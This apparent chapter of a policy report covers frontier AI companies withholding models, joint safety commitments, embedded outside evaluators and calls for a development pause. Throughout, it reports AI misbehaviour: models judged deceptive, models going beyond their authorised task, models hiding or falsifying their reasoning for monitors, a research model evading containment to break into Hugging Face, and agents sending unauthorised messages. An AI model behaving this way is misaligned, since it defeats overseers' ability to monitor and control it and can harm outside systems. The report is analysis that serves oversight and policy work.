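Later that September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised task and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor':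 OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI responded much better here than it did with GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025, because it detected the fault and made its decision before any customer had the model. But it planned to use the same base model for further research, according to *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026). The base model is the product of pre-training, so OpenAI could keep much of what it had paid for.

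A company may also keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic said in August that it had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one. Its staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

By November, Mills (2026) had reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. According to the sources, some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them,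 and many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely.

Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, so it is unclear how common each view was, but neither company denied in its published reply that the problem existed. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

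The table compares what each company held back. "Not restricted" means that the company announced no limit.

| Case | Length | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No delay | Not restricted | Not restricted | Went ahead with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | 8 weeks, including 25 days for safety | Not restricted | Not restricted | Delayed |
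| Mythos, April 2026 | About 2 months until Fable 5 | Not restricted | Not restricted | Selected partners only |
| Astra, summer 2026 | 2 weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Partly stopped | Partly stopped | Delayed |
| Model 2, August 2026 | Indefinite | Not restricted | Heavy use | None planned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Permanent | Research on the base model to continue | Not restricted | Cancelled |

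OpenAI went furthest with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. It deactivated the model (Fortune, 2026), which also ended internal use, though OpenAI had never meant to sell it.

A developer can increase its lead by withholding a model from release while using it internally. Suppose a new model allows researchers to work 50% faster, and the company that built it keeps it internal for six months. Its own researchers do nine months' work in that time. If the company had sold access, its rivals' researchers could have worked faster too. The company can also train its next model on the chips it would have needed to serve customers.

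A company could spend those extra three months of work on safety, but outsiders would have trouble checking. Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but does much less about a model that breaks out of a test or deceives the staff who rely on it. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed pre-training for a recent model to allow for more security. If so, Anthropic has also held back some training.

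## How long have joint safety commitments taken to agree and carry out?

Frontier developers made joint safety commitments with governments at the White House in July 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and at the White House again in September 2026. Reaching agreement took between two and a half weeks and almost seven months, depending partly on which event counts as the start. Some companies carried out parts of these commitments within days, while others had still not carried out theirs long after the deadline.

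### The White House commitments of 2023

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. By then, ChatGPT had been public for five months and GPT-4 for seven weeks. The same day, the administration announced that several developers would let the public attack their models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in August, and the test took place on schedule.

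Broader promises took 78 days. On July 21, President Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House to announce them, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The seven companies made eight commitments. They would test new models for dangers before release, with outside help, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

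Eleven weeks is quick for seven competitors to reach an agreement, but the leading companies were already doing much of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release and had published a long report on the model's dangers. The promises about particular models also applied only to future models more powerful than the best then available, so no company had to change a product already on sale.

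The companies agreed to start immediately and to continue until laws covered much the same issues, but most of the commitments had no deadline. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI carried out one part within five days of the announcement by setting up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and practices, on July 26, 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined the commitments on September 12, 2023. Apple joined on July 26, 2024, just over a year after the first seven.

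Two years after the announcement, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. This is worrying because stolen weights are one of the few problems that a later rollback can't fix.

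These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security but no public description of it would score zero. Companies have sensible reasons to keep security details from potential thieves, but they could publish an outside auditor's verdict without revealing those details. A company can also score higher than its safeguards deserve by describing them well. OpenAI had the top score in 2025, yet a year later it was running dangerous tests without the monitoring it used elsewhere. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that outsiders can verify.

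### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul agreement grew out of the first international AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Before the summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. South Korea agreed to co-host the next meeting, planned for about six months later. On May 21, 2024, 201 days after Bletchley ended, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

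Much of that time was due to the diplomatic calendar. A summit sets a deadline but gives participants little reason to finish early. The extra time did bring in a wider group than the White House had assembled. The 16 signatories included Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea, as well as xAI and most of the big American developers.

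Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring a severe risk below the threshold in its framework. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these promises, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

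The Paris summit opened on February 10, 2025, so the companies had 265 days to publish their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before Seoul, though Google DeepMind did so only four days before. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI took nearly the full 265 days, publishing in the first ten days of February.

About 10 of the original 16 signatories met the deadline, going by METR's lists of published frameworks and counting xAI, whose document was marked as a draft. xAI said it would finish the document within three months and took a little over six. The twelve frameworks METR counted in December 2025 also include those of Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments after the Seoul summit, but still none from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

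Ten of the 16 companies published the document they had promised, which is a mediocre result for a promise that required nothing else. The result is better among the companies with the most capable models, nearly all of which published. But the six that didn't include Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16, and a coordinated slowdown would be much harder without Chinese developers.

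A company can publish a safety framework on time and still not follow it. The best-known dispute over whether a company kept its commitments is about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released an experimental version to the public on March 25, 2025, and published the model's first safety report, a six-page model card, 22 days later on April 16. Critics thought the report was late and had far too little detail. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that its models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, went through rigorous safety checks.

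This defence had some basis. The Seoul text requires openness but sets no deadline, and the 2023 White House commitments require a report on each significant new public release without saying when it is due. Google also regarded the March version as an experiment, but that argument is weak because the public could use the model. That April, OpenAI launched an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and reversed it within five days, so a report that took 22 days would have come out after the update was withdrawn.

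### The Joint Commitment of 2026

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the third agreement at the White House on September 29, 70 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in and 17 days after several of those executives endorsed slower development. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models got into real systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic alone had reported four cases by the end of September.

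The document's title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier agreements, did not sign.

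The text fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls that each company must have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
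- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The wording about hacking is clearly a response to that summer's incidents. The accord covers training as well as deployment, which improves on a rule that begins at release, because most of the harm at Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But companies promised only to resolve issues "promptly", with no limit in hours or days, and the accord sets no deadline for creating the four layers.

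Trump's AI "constitution" also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Amodei calling it only "a start" and reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later.

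The companies could sign within weeks partly because they had little left to concede. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several already had some of the safeguards. She also notes that such safeguards sometimes fail, as OpenAI's did when its model got around the mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI would have satisfied much of the accord on paper before the break-in.

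The six companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards as models improve. If they use those meetings to settle what counts as a serious incident and whom to call, they could respond faster in a future emergency when several of them face the same fault.

### Embedded evaluators: the promise

The accord's promise of outside evaluation is the easiest to track to delivery, because two signatories had already promised something stronger. On September 12, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that their access would be permanent. Altman responded the same day by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

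Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release, without working inside the companies. An embedded evaluator can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. This could help developers detect problems and decide what to do sooner. At OpenAI, staff noticed the agents' odd behaviour about seven weeks before the break-in, and two employees had warned executives about weak monitoring months earlier. An embedded evaluator who heard either concern could have taken it to the board without worrying about the release schedule.

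Two groups quickly set out what good access would require. On September 18 more than 100 researchers and others, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, candid one-to-one conversations with staff, full editorial control and protection from retaliation. Companies could ask for redactions, but only for a limited time and to protect things such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also wanted the evaluators' organisations to have no other significant business with the company.

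Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It suggested starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment, which were also the weak points in the Hugging Face incident. The paper also called for clear ways to escalate concerns, which matter because evaluators can't order a company to stop anything.

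### Embedded evaluators: the delivery

Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for embedded evaluations. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so its independence is less obvious than a non-profit's would be.

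On October 15, 33 days after the pledge, Anthropic said it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The company compared the arrangement to the resident examiners regulators place inside the largest banks.

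METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come close to what the AI Evaluator Forum asked for. But unlike a bank examiner, whose access is backed by law, METR can stay only as long as Anthropic allows it. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

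OpenAI took about twice as long and delivered less. On November 16, 65 days after Altman's promise, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four organisations, each with its own assignment: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research has the broadest project. Six of its staff will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says they will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether monitors would notice the reasoning behind it. If OpenAI had commissioned this work in the spring, it would have covered the right areas.

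METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed limits and can test copies of the model saved at different points in training. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on a separate test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). The pilot lasts six weeks and was due to begin in early December, at least 80 days after the promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can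 read their unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

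| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Amodei promised permanent access | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Systems | Roughly what internal risk assessors use | Selected models, records and tools |
| Staff | Encouraged to talk as they would to colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff not approved in advance |
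| Company veto | None | OpenAI can't stop Apollo publishing a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Wider redactions; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She compared their position to that of an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

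The limits on publication are probably a bigger problem. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an internal research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face break-in. If Transluce found another model like it, Transluce couldn't tell the public. But Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with influence would find out.

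Apollo has a different restriction. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo couldn't establish it independently, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions. Reporting refusals would still have some value, since a series of them would look bad for OpenAI, but it would be much less useful than reporting the ignored warning.

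OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation has no established standards, that the assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Starting small is reasonable when outsiders will handle secrets worth billions of dollars, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. But Altman promised more than a pilot, and Anthropic, which faced the same lack of standards, agreed to much more in half the time.

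Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He thinks the programme plausibly does fulfil the accord. The accord requires an independent outside evaluator but does not specify how much access the evaluator gets, so signing it gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one Altman had set 17 days earlier. Joint commitments risk lowering the standard in this way whenever the least willing company has to accept the text.

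Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had all publicly supported embedding evaluators by September 18, but none of their companies appears to have named its evaluators or published terms by the end of November. Meta and Nvidia don't appear to have done either. Two months is a short time to arrange something this delicate, and some companies may be negotiating in private.

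Even after evaluators have started work, they may not be present when an incident happens. If Transluce had begun a six-week pilot on May 12, when OpenAI's agents sent their first unauthorised message, it would have finished on June 23. The monitoring alert came on June 27 and the break-in began on July 10. This timing supports GovAI's recommendation of continuous assessment. Before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

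### Days taken and duties to stop

The first column of figures in the table depends on which event is treated as the trigger. For the 2026 accord, the figure is 70 days if counted from OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, or 17 days if counted from the executives' statements on September 12.

| Agreement | Trigger | Trigger to signature or announcement | Signature or announcement to action | Must anyone stop? |
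|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Meeting on May 4, 2023 | 78 days | 5 days to the Frontier Model Forum; no deadline for most promises | No |
| Seoul commitments | End of the Bletchley summit, November 2, 2023 | 201 days | 265 days to the deadline, which about 10 of 16 companies met | Yes, above thresholds the company sets itself |
| Joint Commitment | OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 | 70 days | 16 days to METR's access at Anthropic, 48 to OpenAI's agreements | No |

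The 16 days make the accord look more effective than it was, because Anthropic had already promised to admit evaluators when it signed and would probably have done so anyway. Anthropic took 33 days from the pledges of September 12, and OpenAI took 65.

Only the Seoul commitments require a company to stop developing or deploying a model. Each company decides for itself when that requirement applies, and there is no penalty for deciding wrongly. OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 is the closest any signatory has come to acting on such a rule, but OpenAI's framework predates the Seoul commitments, so the company might well have paused anyway.

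Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its automatic pause is hard to reconcile with what it promised in Seoul. The company could answer that its safeguards keep the risks acceptable, so it has no duty to stop. No court or committee is responsible for deciding whether that is right. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, says that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The essay proposes principles for legislation, which could create the requirement that all these voluntary agreements lack.

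## Have calls for an industry-wide pause slowed anyone down?

In 2023 thousands of people asked AI companies to stop training stronger models for six months, and no leading company announced a pause. In 2026 the companies' leaders began calling for slower development. By early December Anthropic had delayed one training run by at least six weeks, but it and its main rivals had also released stronger models.

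### The letter of March 2023

The first big call for a pause was an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated it March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key developers and to be verifiable by outsiders. If the companies couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories said, governments should impose a moratorium.

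The labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules and put them into practice, and outside experts would audit the results. The rules would have to make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep selling their existing products and continue most other research.

Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a limit on the total computation in a training run, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The organisers admitted that the new regulators and other institutions they wanted would take longer than six months to create. They also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

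Supporters of a pause cited the precedent of the biologists who stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. But most of those biologists worked at universities, so they had much less to lose from a pause than a company with products to sell and rivals close behind.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures on March 29, when the letter became news, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, whom the organisers had consulted on the text, also signed that day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total eventually reached 31,810. A few early names were false because the letter leaked before the organisers were ready to check who was signing.

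OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had no comment on the first day. In April, Altman said that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

Critics disagreed with the letter for different, sometimes opposite, reasons. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought a pause would hold back useful work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, did not sign because he thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whose research the letter cites, objected that it focused on hypothetical future systems and neglected people AI was already harming. The organisers replied that they took both kinds of harm seriously.

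### What developers did during the six months

Counting from the date on the letter, the six months ended on September 22, 2023. During that time:

- Google combined its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind, released the language model PaLM 2 and announced that it was training a successor, Gemini.
- Anthropic released Claude 2.
- Meta released Llama 2 and let people download its weights.
- OpenAI opened GPT-4 to software developers in general.
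- Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. He had incorporated it on March 9, two weeks before the date on the letter he signed.

Most of this was compatible with the letter's exact request, because the letter covered only training and PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2 were all weaker than GPT-4. Gemini was the clearest breach, since Google reported in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. OpenAI may have complied by coincidence, if Altman was right that it had no plans to train GPT-5 soon, but nobody outside the company could check. No government imposed a moratorium on training.

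The organisers said within days that the letter was having an effect. UNESCO had used it to urge governments to act faster on AI ethics. In the same week, a campaign group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The White House summoned the leaders of four AI companies about six weeks after the letter, and seven companies made voluntary commitments in July.

This order of events fits the claim that the letter changed the debate, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already alarming politicians, and the White House might well have acted without the letter. The letter probably made it more respectable to worry in public about losing control of AI. But developers took much longer than six months to write safety rules. Several of the frameworks they promised in Seoul came out only in February 2025, almost two years after the letter, and each company wrote its own.

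Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense". In his September 2026 essay, he argues that the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so researchers would have learned little from them about how to make powerful AI safe. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to the letter's own plan, because companies did not need a more advanced model to agree on audits, reporting rules or conditions for stopping.

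In September 2025 the institute organised a stronger statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. It collected more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter, but the leading companies carried on.

### Employees ask for a way to slow down

The next important call came in July 2026 from employees of frontier companies, in a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,171 signatures at one point and later 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

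These insiders asked for much less than the 2023 signatories had. They asked the government to help make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask any company to slow down. One of them, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

A few weeks later, AI companies briefly seemed to have slowed down anyway. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood on August 19 to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. OpenAI's partial training pause accounted for some of the lull, and the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

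### The days before September 12

Several things then happened very quickly, most of them described by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*:

- On September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. OpenAI said the same day that it had built an "automated research intern".
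- On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.
- Also on September 8, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

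Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September 11 Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rivals, though he expected agreement to be difficult. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so slower development might have been convenient for reasons unrelated to safety.

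The companies were under political pressure too. On September 13, the midterm elections were 51 days away. Members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that visible restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. That would give even an executive with no safety worries a reason to support a slower pace.

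### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 am Eastern time on September 12. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

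Musk, whose AI company was by then called SpaceXAI, replied an hour later that "Dario is right." He had signed the 2023 letter but stayed out of that summer's industry calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 pm Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. At 7 pm Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

None of the three replies named a model its author's company would delay, a limit it would observe or a date it would start. Amodei's only immediate commitment was to admit embedded evaluators. The rivals could agree in nine hours because they were agreeing only on a direction, and the next day Berkowitz wondered whether they even meant the same thing by "slow".

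Altman said OpenAI didn't need new legislation or an exemption from competition law before it addressed safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). That removes one possible excuse for waiting. He also said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do, and would do it better as a private company. Postponing a share sale doesn't slow any training, but it could cost OpenAI money.

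### Who objected

The Trump administration already opposed slowing down. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. ABC News listed President Trump's pushback, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, made the same argument about China and then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture" (getting rules written to suit the companies they regulate) or an election stunt. Sacks opposed the slowdown, but his test is fair, because a company that believes it is moving too fast can usually slow down on its own.

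Other critics doubted that the companies should be in charge of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. The company in front may benefit from a slowdown because it keeps its lead. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

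No Chinese developer or official made a matching statement that weekend. Amodei accepted part of the objection about China, writing that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them. He later estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The organisers of the 2023 letter thought its six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up, but a pause of that length would now use up between half and all of that lead. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't limit what either country trains.

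### What the companies did next

The leading companies kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Google also released two models, Hydrogen and Neon.

These releases show no sign of slower progress. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take a little over four months, but this one took about two. Two releases are too few to establish a new trend.

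Anthropic's fundraising also suggests faster development. On November 19 the company sold shares to the public for about $81 billion, the largest such sale on record, according to the Associated Press. It could spend some of that on safety, but it can also now afford many more chips, and its new shareholders will expect growth.

There is better evidence of restraint in training. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It had resumed by October 24, after a security overhaul, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause probably lasted at least three weeks and was OpenAI's second in about two months. But the company had stopped some training after an incident in July, before anyone signed up to pacing, so it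 might well have paused in September without Amodei's essay.

Anthropic's delay is more closely connected to the September call. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted this. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it hasn't met its safety standards by January. The company was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

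| Company | Its leader's position on September 12 | Known delays by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow the growth of capabilities | Pre-training of its next model put off by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Agreed | Training of its most capable models stopped in September and resumed by late October; GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |
| Google DeepMind | The direction is right, the details are unsettled | None announced |
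| xAI | Agreed | None announced |

Based on this record, the September call slowed perhaps one company, the one whose chief executive made it. The six-week delay still matters because it is about half of a three-month lead over another American developer. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where such leads rarely last more than a few months.

### Is Anthropic's delay a real slowdown?

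StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pre-training one set of models and be moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. A third said that moving researchers to safety work, as Anthropic had done, would be an expensive and odd thing to do for show.

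The suspicion about post-training is reasonable because a company can make a model much more capable without pre-training a new one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which did about equally well at predicting unseen data, the usual measure of pre-training, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic itself has warned that a limit on pre-training would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning, or to spend the time finding better ways to train.

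A six-week delay in pre-training could therefore slow Anthropic's progress by anywhere from almost nothing to six weeks, depending on how the company uses its researchers and chips in the meantime. Anthropic could help outsiders judge the effect by publishing how much computing power it used for each kind of training before and during the delay. METR's evaluators, who already work inside Anthropic, might also be able to check.

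Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says it wants a full stop. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on superintelligence but calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

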